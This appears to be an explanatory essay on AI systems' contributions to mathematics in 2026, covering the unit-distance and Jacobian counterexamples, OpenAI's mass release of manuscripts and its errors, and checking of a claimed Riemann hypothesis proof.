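Most of the Erdős problems that AI systems had settled by the spring of 2026 were little known outside Bloom's website. AI systems then helped disprove two conjectures known to mathematicians in many fields. In May, an OpenAI model refuted Erdős's unit-distance conjecture with an argument from algebraic number theory. In July, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 helped find a formula that refutes the Jacobian conjecture and that a computer can check in seconds.

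### The unit-distance conjecture

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Evenly spaced points on a line give n−1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős rescaled a grid to get n^(1+c/log log n) pairs, where c is a positive constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks to zero very slowly as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, so that the number of pairs is at most n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that tends to zero. The best proven upper bound, from 1984, is of order n^(4/3).

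The grid has so many pairs because of how whole numbers factorise. If we treat the point (a, b) as the complex number a + bi, then 5 = (2+i)(2−i) and 13 = (3+2i)(3−2i). Multiplying 2+i by 3+2i gives 4+7i, while multiplying it by 3−2i gives 8−i, and both are √65 from the origin. Together, all such combinations give each point well inside the grid 16 others at distance √65, and dividing every coordinate by √65 makes those distances equal to one. Each further prime that factorises in this way doubles the number of combinations, but it also makes the distance longer, so the grid has to be bigger and most of the gain disappears.

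OpenAI's model applied the same idea to larger number fields. A number field is a system of numbers made by adding roots of polynomials to the fractions, and its degree is how many fractions it takes to specify one member. Erdős used more and more primes in the field of numbers a + bi, which has degree two. The new proof instead keeps the primes fixed and uses fields of higher and higher degree, where a single prime can split into many pairs of factors.

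*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified version of the proof that uses only the prime 101. In a suitable field of degree 2f, this prime splits into f pairs of factors, so the number of combinations grows exponentially with f. Some combinations don't correspond to any number in the field, so the proof sorts the combinations into classes and compares the members of the largest class with one another, which always yields numbers in the field of length one. Keeping only the largest class loses some combinations, and there may be a second loss because the field's members are too thinly spread. A construction by Golod and Shafarevich gives an infinite sequence of fields in which each loss is at most a fixed number to the power f. Using high powers of the factors of 101 gives enough combinations to outweigh both losses.

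To turn these numbers into points, the proof describes each member of the field by f complex coordinates. It takes the members whose coordinates lie in a suitable box and plots one coordinate of each as a point in the plane. Adding one of the special numbers to a member moves its point by exactly one unit. Suppose the set has n ≤ A^f points, and an average point has at least B^f others one unit away, where A and B are constants greater than one. Then B^f is at least n^δ, with δ = log B / log A. Since δ does not depend on f, the exponent of n in the number of pairs one unit apart stays above one however large the set becomes.

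The model's own proof gave no value for δ, and the simplified version gives about 6 × 10^(−38). Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, sharpened each step and obtained 0.014114. The known upper bound allows values up to 1/3. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) searches by computer for parameters in Sawin's argument that give better exponents.

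### Why nine mathematicians thought it mattered

OpenAI (2026) announced the result on 20 May together with the paper by Alon and colleagues, in which each of the nine authors comments on it. Noga Alon wrote that he had heard Erdős mention the problem in several lectures, and that he thought it fair to say every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about it. Bloom pointed to the prize for a proof or disproof, which Erdős had raised from $300 to $500 by 1995.

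On 16 April, before anyone knew that AI would solve the problem, Bloom had also included it in a list of the top ten Erdős problems. He wrote the list because some people had concluded from AI's earlier successes that all of Erdős's questions were trivial. He expected AI to make progress on at least a couple of the ten eventually, but not as soon as one month later.

Daniel Litt called the result the first produced autonomously by AI that he found exciting in itself, rather than as a sign of things to come. Timothy Gowers said he would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation, and Jacob Tsimerman said he would have accepted it for any journal. Gowers admitted that he lacked the background to assess the number theory in detail, so the number theorists' opinions of the argument carry more weight. Arul Shankar found the argument extremely ingenious,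 and Melanie Matchett Wood called it a beautiful application of number theory to a natural question.

The nine were not wholly independent of OpenAI. Its staff had asked Litt to check the proof, and Quanta Magazine reports that Tsimerman announced in July that he was leaving academia to work at the company. But the nine gave specific praise, and several also expressed reservations.

### Why a disproof counted for less

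Gowers at first thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether it might soon be all over for mathematicians, and was greatly relieved to learn the next morning that the model had disproved it. Larry Guth and Nets Katz had introduced powerful new tools to solve a related Erdős problem about the number of different distances, but these tools had not settled the unit-distance problem, so a proof seemed to need another major idea. Gowers could more easily imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, though he did not claim that this had happened.

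He then suggested measuring how hard a proof is to find by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, because someone without the hints could try all 2^k possibilities. Ten bits of hints would save about a thousand attempts, and forty bits about a trillion. For unit distances, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample and the second to generalise Erdős's grid. Sawin suggested a third, to use fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. Gowers suspected that the full series was fairly short and that Guth and Katz's proof would need a much longer one, but he called this wild speculation.

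The first hint is more useful than its length suggests, because most mathematicians believed the conjecture. Gowers had thought about the problem a little but never considered trying to disprove it. Bloom thinks most of the human effort went into looking for a proof. Eighty years of failure were therefore good evidence that a proof would be hard to find, but much weaker evidence that a counterexample would be. Specialists had similarly concentrated on one approach to Problem 1196.

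Even someone looking for a counterexample could easily have given up. Sawin explained that the most natural generalisation replaces the numbers a + bi with a single larger field, which gives Erdős's bound again whichever field one chooses. Nothing in that calculation suggests trying a sequence of fields. Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but this is hard to control and often fails.

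Wood nevertheless believed that if someone had assembled the same experts a month earlier to find a counterexample, they would have succeeded in about the time they spent studying the model's proof. Her claim is plausible, but nobody had a reason to assemble the experts, and asking them for a counterexample would have given them Gowers's first hint. Tsimerman also warned that it is always tempting to call a proof obvious once it is complete.

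Bloom asked whether mathematicians now understood discrete geometry better, and answered with "a moderated yes". The proof showed that number theory is much more relevant to such questions than people had suspected. But it did not introduce the powerful geometric tools or structural results that a proof of the conjecture would probably have required. He was a little less impressed when he learned that the result was a counterexample, and less again when he saw that it generalised Erdős's own construction. His reservation is partly about AI's ability, like Gowers's, but also about significance, because mathematicians had hoped to learn something from a proof that they could not learn from the disproof.

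Wood was also concerned that the announcement did not show how often AI systems had wrongly claimed to have a proof, and that the model's paper did not properly cite closely related ideas. Readers usually assume that a human author who leaves out a reference didn't know the work, but they can't safely assume this about a model trained on the literature. Victor Wang thought the model had probably used papers by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna on towers of number fields. He asked whether mathematicians who post their work freely intend AI companies to have it too.

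### Similar results from other systems

Wood's concern about unseen failures matters when judging the model's ability from this disproof. OpenAI found the disproof while testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems, so it was one success among an unstated number of attempts. Similar results from other systems make it less likely that this one was luck.

Within days, Anthropic employees said that Claude Mythos had also disproved the conjecture. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem* reports that isolated copies of the model worked on the problem, and then one copy summarised their ideas for others. Mythos often took a different route from OpenAI's model, but it reportedly found OpenAI's route too. An Anthropic engineer praised its "cute, simple proof", while Litt called the result "a bit worse" than OpenAI's.

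A one-page proof by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, gives a weaker result that still refutes Erdős's original conjecture, which was that n^(1+C/log log n) is an upper bound for some constant C. Alpöge showed that no C works, but the extra term in his exponent may still shrink to zero, so his argument doesn't refute the n^(1+o(1)) version, for which Erdős offered the $500. His proof uses fields made by adding the square roots of primes such as 3, 7 and 11. These fields are easier to handle than Golod and Shafarevich's. Reservoir's *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* describes a Lean version that AI systems produced in one working day in June. It credits Alpöge and doesn't mention Mythos, so this may not be the proof that Anthropic's staff had announced.

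*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports a closer match to OpenAI's argument. A system running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, without internet access, reached the argument's central structure and wrote a 22-page draft after 15 rounds of exploration. But anyone who ran a system on this problem after 20 May already knew, as OpenAI had not, that the conjecture was false and that AI could disprove it.

### The Jacobian conjecture

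The Jacobian conjecture is about when one polynomial map can reverse another. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has an inverse that sends (x, y) to (x − y², y). The Jacobian determinant, an expression made from a map's partial derivatives, describes how the map stretches space near each point. If the determinant isn't zero at a point, the map sends nearby points to different places, so it has an inverse close to that point. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller proposed that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, a single polynomial map reverses the original everywhere.

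Alpöge announced on X that the conjecture was false on 19 July 2026, during the World Cup final. He had used Claude Fable 5 and credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question. Writing u for 1 + xy, his map sends the point (x, y, z) to a point with these three coordinates:

- u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The three polynomials have degrees 7, 6 and 4, and the determinant is −2 everywhere, as *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) notes. But the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). No inverse can send that point back to three different points, so the conjecture is false for three variables. It is also false for any larger number of variables, because one can add extra ones that the map leaves unchanged.

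Anyone can check the three points by hand and the determinant with an algebra program. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz also verified both within a day in Isabelle, a proof checker comparable to Lean (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026). They proved that the map has no polynomial inverse and extended the result to every higher dimension. The risk of misformalization was small because the statement uses only polynomials and their derivatives.

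The two-variable case remains open, and Liu says it is the one experts mostly care about. Adding unchanged variables would turn a two-variable counterexample into one in three or more variables, but a counterexample in more variables doesn't necessarily give one in two. The two-variable conjecture was therefore always at least as likely to be true as the others. It is also the first case that isn't easy, since a one-variable polynomial with constant derivative is a straight line. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (2026) cites a theorem of Moh that confirms the two-variable conjecture up to degree 100, so a two-variable counterexample cannot have a degree as low as that of Alpöge's formula.

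### What Tao's explanation added

Alpöge's formula showed that the conjecture was false, but not why. In the blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Tao estimated how unlikely such a counterexample looked. The Jacobian determinant of a degree-seven map in three variables can have degree 18, so well over a thousand coefficients must vanish for it to be constant. A general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. He concluded that a brute-force search was unlikely to find such a map.

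Others had already explained the formula geometrically, and two days after the announcement Tao published a more elementary explanation. It starts by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one, which gives a cubic. The cubic t(s − t/2)(s + t/2), for example, has three linear factors. Any of them can be the linear polynomial, with the product of the other two as the quadratic, so three different pairs give the same cubic.

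Near any one pair whose polynomials share no root, however, multiplication is reversible. A small change to the cubic moves its roots only slightly, so one can still tell which root belongs to the linear polynomial. Tao imposes one equation that rules out shared roots and fixes how the two polynomials are scaled. He then fixes one coefficient of the cubic, which leaves three dimensions for the pairs and three for the cubics.

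This explains, with little calculation, why the map has an inverse near each point but not overall. Tao still had to show that a polynomial change of coordinates turns the set of allowed pairs into ordinary three-dimensional space. He verified by calculation that this works for one type of slice, but he had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it. In the new coordinates, multiplication becomes Alpöge's map, up to trivial changes of variable. The three points that Alpöge listed correspond to the three ways of splitting the cubic above.

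Mathematicians didn't need the explanation to accept that the conjecture was false, but with it they can see which parts of the construction would have to change in a search for other counterexamples.

### Fame, method and consequences

The Jacobian result was the bigger news story. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* notes that Stephen Smale had put the conjecture on his 1998 list of problems for the next century, and that New Scientist called it the hardest maths problem AI had yet cracked. But Smale's list and the headlines refer to the conjecture as a whole, while specialists are mainly interested in the two-variable case. Specialists did want an answer to the famous unit distance question, though many had hoped the conjecture would be proved. In his paper with Epoch AI, Bloom counts this result among three AI solutions to famous Erdős problems that together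 represent a watershed for AI in mathematical research.

The unit-distance proof came with a method that specialists could study immediately. Most of its ingredients were already known, but letting the degree of the fields grow was new to this problem. The Jacobian counterexample came as a formula, and mathematicians worked out a method afterwards. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) suggests that the AI combined learned intuition with extensive computational search. This is a guess, though Tao's estimate makes an unguided search unlikely. The essay adds that neither result required an extensive new theory. After the unit-distance announcement, François Charton of the startup AxiomMath made a similar point about AI in general, telling Physics World that "theory building is completely out of reach right now".

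The two results also differ in who can check them. Litt was soon convinced by the unit-distance proof, but he already knew the relevant number theory. Wang said checking went smoothly because the simplified argument takes only a few pages, and people might have been less willing to check a longer one. Readers could check the Jacobian counterexample themselves and be certain of it without trusting Anthropic or an expert.

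Mathematicians were surprised that the unit-distance conjecture was false and that the disproof used number theory. They had more warning that the Jacobian conjecture might be false, because Pinchuk had already found a map of the real plane that sends different points to the same place even though its Jacobian determinant, which is not constant, is never zero. Some of the reaction in July was to the speed of AI's progress rather than to the mathematics, as the title of Roytburg's *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (2026) suggests. That kind of surprise soon fades and is a poor guide to a theorem's importance.

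Follow-up work is better evidence of significance. After the unit-distance result, four mathematicians including Bloom used related techniques to disprove a version of Erdős's sum-product conjecture. They found sets of real numbers whose sums and products both grow more slowly than expected. *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026) also uses number fields of high degree, for a problem about points with a line through each. The author had hoped for a modest improvement and credits GPT-5.6 Pro with the decisive idea that gave the best possible exponent. However, Sawin found serious obstacles to using the method for the distinct-distances problem or for unit distances in three dimensions.

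Alpöge's map has also led to other results, mostly closer to the original conjecture. The Hessian conjecture is a similar claim about maps that are the gradient of a single polynomial. *A five-variable counterexample to the Hessian conjecture* (2026) builds its example from Alpöge's map, leaving only the four-variable case open. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) derives essentially the same map as Alpöge's from the polynomial x + x²y. By November, Arno van den Essen had found a new counterexample, which *Around the base ideal and the base locus of a Keller map* (2026) calls very beautiful.

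A counterexample that takes seconds to check can therefore matter as much as a new method, because how long a result takes to check doesn't affect what people learn from it. Alpöge's map ended the search for a proof in three or more variables, and the explanations of it have given algebraists a way to build such maps. So far the unit-distance result has probably been more significant, because its method has helped settle questions about sums, products and lines as well as distances. That judgement rests on only a few months of follow-up work. If the factorisation idea behind Alpöge's map helps settle the two-variable case, the Jacobian result could matter more.

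## OpenAI's release of hundreds of results at once

Specialists could spend weeks on the unit-distance and Jacobian results because each came out separately. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten results together, and on 6 October it released 722 manuscripts. Mathematicians then had to choose which results to read before they could judge whether any of them mattered.

### The ten results of August

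An internal version of Astra, the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra, found the ten August results. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes new limits on how densely spheres can pack in high dimensions and on the size of error-correcting codes. It also includes a solution to Ehrhart's problem about the volume of convex bodies, three results on the limits of computation, and two that settle Erdős problems. One of these, Problem 183, is related to the red-and-blue question that Erdős approached by tossing coins. The problem is to find how many points guarantee a triangle with three sides of the same colour when k colours are allowed. The model showed that this number grows faster than any fixed number raised to the power k.

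The remaining two results are about groups, which are systems of reversible operations such as the symmetries of a shape. A group is sofic if rearrangements of finite sets can approximate any finite part of it as closely as one likes. Mathematicians had proved several old conjectures for all sofic groups, but nobody knew whether every group was sofic. The model constructed one that is not, so those proofs do not cover every group, and specialists can now look for counterexamples to the conjectures among non-sofic groups.

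The model disproved Alain Connes's rigidity conjecture, which says that for certain unusually rigid groups, the von Neumann algebra of the group determines the group completely. A group's von Neumann algebra is an infinite-dimensional object that usually preserves only some information about the group.

OpenAI called the existence of non-sofic groups "a central open question in group theory". OpenAI is not a neutral judge of its own results, but earlier theorems about sofic groups support the description. Liu lists the same two results among important AI work, and adds that researchers in the field said key ideas may have come from their unpublished work. This complaint is some evidence that the problems mattered, because it suggests people were already working on them. If the complaint is right, the theorems are weaker evidence of the model's ability, and the researchers deserve much of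 the credit.

A literature search can't show whether an AI system drew on unpublished work. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University was working on the Navier–Stokes problem when OpenAI announced its own proof in September. According to ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*, he said it was still unclear whether mathematicians who use AI models had unknowingly supplied information that let an AI system finish before them. OpenAI has denied using his ideas.

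Correctness was less of a concern. OpenAI's staff prepared the manuscripts with the model, which then wrote each argument in Lean.

OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find the ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in total, or about $200 per solution. Tokens are the small units of text that companies charge for when a model is used. The estimate covers only successes, which makes the cost per solution look low. OpenAI described the ten as a selection and did not say how many problems the model had tried. When Epoch AI tested GPT-6 Astra on Bloom's 68 problems and included the cost of failed attempts, each solution cost about $10,000, though the problems were different from OpenAI's.

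### What the October release contained

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the October results to an unnamed "internal frontier model". The 722 manuscripts belong to 372 families. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* explains that a family may contain several proofs of one result, or consequences of it, so the number of separate discoveries is closer to 372 than to 722.

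This is partly why press counts differ. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) reports more than 350 findings, and ČT24 reports 377 results. Techno-Science's 719 matches the original 722 minus three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew the next day. Those withdrawals do not explain another reported figure, 706.

OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company published the results it judged significant enough. The 372 families equal about 9% of the number of problems, but this is not a success rate, because OpenAI may have left out correct solutions it thought minor, a family need not correspond to exactly one problem, and some of the published proofs may be wrong.

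In August, OpenAI did not disclose even a rough total of the problems its model had attempted. Google DeepMind's run through 700 Erdős problems showed how much a success rate changes how a single proof should be judged. Andrew Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve as well. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quotes him, in Spanish, as saying, "That is how open science works."

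It is also unclear who chose the questions. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspected that the model had posed some of them itself, because they were so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer *Scientific American*'s question about this. If the model did invent a question, there is no record of failed human attempts by which to judge it.

OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, and that each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. If this is accurate, the theorems are much stronger evidence of the model's ability than they would be if experts had steered it. However, OpenAI did not release the prompts. Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, advises treating the claim as unverified until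 other people can use the model and replicate the results.

### Withdrawals and errors

The repository had Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a company representative told Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn research, that about half the results had been released without full verification. If the other half were fully verified, OpenAI may have checked about 8% of the results in some way other than Lean, or the two figures may count different things.

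On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. The company revised fourteen more, repairing proofs, correcting claims and clarifying assumptions. OpenAI says it found these problems in an internal audit, but Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, says outside experts found the error behind the withdrawals.

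Alex Townsend of Cornell University was not surprised that one mistake had spread through several manuscripts. He thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Mathematicians had had the 722 papers for only one day, too little time to read them all, so three withdrawals do not show that the error rate is low.

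OSVerify, a proof-checking program, later found a mistake in each of eleven manuscripts. It uses one AI agent to propose possible errors in a proof and another to decide whether each error is real. Liu, who works with the team behind OSVerify, reports that experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, and that the main conclusions survived revision. The eleven were not a random sample, since each claimed progress on a central problem, so the result doesn't show that every manuscript contains a mistake. The revisions show that the number of withdrawals is a poor measure of the number of errors, because authors can often repair a faulty proof.

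OSVerify misses errors too. In one test, its developers ran it with a deliberately weak model on a collection of AI solutions to First Proof's questions. It caught 58% of the invalid solutions while rejecting no more than 5% of the valid ones. A vote among 16 ordinary AI reviews caught 36% of the invalid solutions.

By late November, nobody had published a verdict on the release as a whole. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. OpenAI had consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel of mathematicians, about how to release the work. ČT24 reports that the panel called the release the beginning, not the completion, of human understanding of these results. The panel has not endorsed the findings.

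### Choosing what to read

OpenAI's list of abstracts ran to about 40 pages, and Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even that overwhelming. Many people started with their own subject. Xiaolei Wu wrote that he recognised "almost all the major open problems in my field" in the group theory section. His comment appears in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of first responses on Proofs and Prompts, a blog about AI and mathematics. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 number theory manuscripts. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof.

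Reading by subject is quick because specialists already know which questions their colleagues care about, but it can hide links between fields. Roman Sauer found a favourite technique of his, replacing a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, in the model's solutions to problems 207 and 335 on OpenAI's list, along with two papers that had developed it. He thought the two problems "could not be farther apart", so a reader who kept to one subject would probably have seen only one of the solutions.

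Newspapers focused on results linked to famous problems. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* highlighted advances related to three of the Millennium Prize Problems, which carry a million-dollar prize each. None of the October manuscripts solves one. As with the Jacobian conjecture, readers cannot tell from a problem's famous name how much of it a paper settles. Liu asks mathematicians not to claim major progress on a famous conjecture after solving a weak variant of it.

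Some readers preferred to start with the results that had Lean proofs. This is a poor way to find the most significant results, because how easy a proof is to write in Lean depends partly on how much of the subject Mathlib already covers. It does make sense for anyone who wants to build on a theorem straight away, and Sutherland's worry is mainly about the unformalized results.

The quality of the writing was no better a guide. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI slop" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them. Screening unsolicited proofs by their writing is usually reasonable, but here it could lead mathematicians to discard a correct proof of an important theorem. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems, so even an eager expert may need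 a clearer explanation.

OpenAI did not submit the papers to journals, so editors played no part in the selection and experts volunteered instead. Henry Wilton objected that not submitting them made it impossible for the community to digest the results. He named three problems on the list that he cares about a lot, and counted at least ten more. He had not yet examined any of them in detail, and expected that checking and absorbing the proofs would take months.

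### First verdicts on the headline claims

The claim that caused the most excitement concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros control how evenly the primes are spread. Under the Riemann hypothesis, every zero, apart from some well-understood ones, has real part 1/2. Mathematicians have known since the nineteenth century that no zero has real part 1, but they could not rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. One of OpenAI's manuscripts claims that no zero has real part above 7/8, which is known as a quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The standard estimate for the number of primes up to x would then be wrong by at most about x^(7/8). The best earlier bounds allow an error that eventually exceeds x raised to any fixed power below 1.

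Tim Santens wrote that he had thought such a result was "complete science fiction". Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said it would have earned a human an "instant Fields Medal", the most famous prize for younger mathematicians. They could judge the statement's importance immediately because number theorists had wanted it for so long. Checking the proof takes much longer, and in November Liu still qualified the importance of the October results with "if correct". On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. If that proof is correct, it supersedes the 7/8 theorem, whose lasting value will then depend on whether its method is useful elsewhere.

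Another manuscript claims to settle the Kakeya conjecture in four dimensions. A Kakeya set contains a line segment of length one in every direction. Such a set can have zero volume, but the conjecture is that it must still have the same dimension as the space around it. Dimension here measures how fast the number of boxes needed to cover the set grows as the boxes shrink. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl announced a proof for three dimensions in 2025, which gave specialists recent evidence of how hard four dimensions might be. The four-dimensional manuscript was among the eleven in which OSVerify found a mistake, but its main conclusion still held after the correction.

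In group theory, Wu was struck by the claim that Thompson's group F is not amenable. The group consists of certain ways of stretching and shrinking parts of an interval. A group is amenable if one can average over it in a way that its own operations leave unchanged. People have announced proofs that F is amenable and proofs that it is not, but those proofs failed. This history is good reason both to want the answer and to distrust a new proof until someone has checked it. Wu had tried the problem many times himself with ChatGPT.

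Wu also noticed some people already claiming that the problems solved in their fields were not so important. They may have been right about particular problems, but unlike Bloom with his top ten, they judged the problems after the solutions had appeared.

### AI-assisted claims on arXiv

The number of new claims was already growing quickly when OpenAI released its manuscripts. For *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, Jin, Ke and Sui (2026) collected all 32,944 mathematics papers that appeared between 1 March and 20 August 2026 on arXiv, where most mathematicians post their work before publication. They had an AI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, answer a questionnaire about each paper and support its answers on AI use with quotations from the paper.

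The model found 1,712 papers whose authors disclosed that AI had made a substantive contribution, most often by helping to construct a proof. The share of such papers rose from 1.4% of submissions in March to 14.1% in the first 20 days of August. Some of this rise could come from authors becoming more willing to disclose their existing use of AI. The count also misses papers whose authors used AI without disclosing it. Jin and colleagues had not finished checking the model's answers by hand.

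The survey also produced 717 records of named open problems, of which 510 are labeled "fully resolved". The label records what the authors claimed, and Jin and colleagues warn that it does not verify anything. Their list of the oldest resolved problems begins with the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, which Trygve Nagell proved in 1948, and includes Lichtman's theorem on primitive sets, for which Alexeev and colleagues had found a shorter proof. The sum-product conjecture appears twice because two papers claimed to disprove it. The number of newly solved problems in the survey must therefore be lower than 510, even if every proof is correct.

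In *OpenFrontiers*, a smaller collection with stricter rules, Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) gathered 110 mathematical problems that remained open into 2026 and were then solved. They excluded announcements without proofs and problems with an earlier published answer. For 85 of the 110, they compiled a complete Lean proof or recomputed an explicit example that settles the question. The published solutions credit an AI system with the key mathematics in 55 cases, and 46 of those name an OpenAI model. The collection is a benchmark and does not cover every problem solved that year.

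### What a reviewer's recommendation is worth

Even if all these proofs were correct, someone would still have to pick out the important ones, which gets harder as the supply grows. Suppose a reviewer flags 80% of important results and, by mistake, 10% of the rest. If 10 of 100 results are important, the reviewer flags 8 of them and 9 others, so 47% of the flagged results are important.

Now suppose AI systems increase the supply to 1,000 results, of which 20 are important. The same reviewer flags 16 important results and 98 others. Mathematics has gained ten important results, but only 14% of the papers the reviewer recommends reading are now important, down from about half.

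To bring the figure back to 47%, the reviewer would have to reduce wrong flags from 10% to about 1.8%. Alternatively, a second reviewer with the same error rates could check the 114 flagged results. If the two reviewers make their mistakes independently, about 13 important results and 10 others will pass both reviews, so 57% of the final selection will be important. But they will miss about 7 of the 20 important results. Real reviewers are also unlikely to err independently, because two people impressed by the same famous name will often make the same mistake.

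The October release may be easier to sort than this example suggests, because OpenAI had already selected the results and specialists such as Wu recognised many of the questions immediately. The papers on arXiv are probably closer to the case with 1,000 results. Jin and colleagues could date 329 of their open-problem records, and 36 of those problems were less than a year old.

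## Checked proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and Navier–Stokes blowup

Mathematicians agreed that the Riemann hypothesis was important long before anyone could prove it. Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November 2026 that he and Claude had a proof, and specialists in Lean certified it a day later. Nobody fully understands the proof yet, so it is unclear how much mathematicians will learn from it. People disagreed about whether OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, answered the famous question about those equations at all.

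### What the hypothesis says about primes

For s greater than 1, Riemann's zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, which equals the product of 1/(1 − p^(−s)) over all primes p. Bernhard Riemann extended the function to complex numbers. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. In 1859 Riemann proposed that all these other zeros have real part 1/2.

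The zeros matter because they limit the error in the standard estimate for the number of primes up to x, which is the integral of 1/log t from 0 to x. If the hypothesis is true, the error grows no faster than about √x × log x. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the estimate is too high by 38,263. The hypothesis would guarantee an error below about 1.1 million. OpenAI's 7/8 theorem from October allows an error of about 32 billion, ignoring constant factors. That is nearly as large as the number of primes, so its bound is useful only for much larger x.

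In August, Alpöge and his Anthropic colleague Ralph Furman published a result that was weaker in another way, a proof that more than 67.25% of the zeros lie on Riemann's line and do not coincide with one another. According to Anthropic, the proof was a by-product of a request to Claude about the Riemann hypothesis itself. But a single zero with real part 0.99 would ruin the estimate for large numbers, whatever the percentage on the line. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* therefore judged that the hypothesis was no closer to a proof.

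Few people doubted that the hypothesis was true. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* notes that Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian had confirmed it by computer for trillions of zeros. Such evidence can mislead. For example, the estimate of the number of primes up to x is too high for every x that anyone has checked, but J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is too low infinitely often. Even so, James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, said in the *New York Times* that mathematicians wanted a proof mainly to learn why the hypothesis was true (reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann hypothesis been solved?*).

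Tao gave a related reason in a March interview quoted by the newsletter Understanding AI. He said mathematicians prize problems like this one partly because they are "pretty sure" that a solution will need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two areas. That prediction about the proof could be wrong even though the statement is important, because someone might have found a proof that used only familiar ideas.

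### What the checkers certified

Alpöge released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no conventional paper. In the note, he admitted to presenting "a complete argument before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he was least sure of higher-rank automorphic forms, highly symmetric functions that number theorists use to study primes. He said that a written version would be unreadable, because Claude's draft was more than 250,000 pages long. He later apologised for a joke about that figure, so it may be unreliable.

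The Lean Focused Research Organization, which promotes the Lean language, and the Mathlib Initiative certified the statement and the proof on 21 November. In a joint announcement quoted by Mint (2026), they expressed "full confidence" in the result.

A flaw in a checking program could have let a false proof through, so the two organisations used several checkers. These included Lean's official kernel, programs written by other people in different languages, and two checkers called con-leche and con-ron. The last two come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Lean source files can also run code when processed, which could in principle interfere with the check. The organisations avoided this by checking an export of the proof that cannot run code.

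They also had to rule out a misformalization, which Maynard had warned about even though he was already 98 or 99 percent certain of the proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matched the version in Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described that version twenty months earlier, so nobody had written it to suit Alpöge's proof. The Mathlib version differs from the usual wording only in excluding the point 1 separately, because the zeta function is infinite there and Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.

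A misformalization is therefore very unlikely. Readers still have to trust the definitions behind the statement, such as the definitions of complex numbers and the zeta function, but many people use and check these in Mathlib.

### Theorems that depended on the hypothesis

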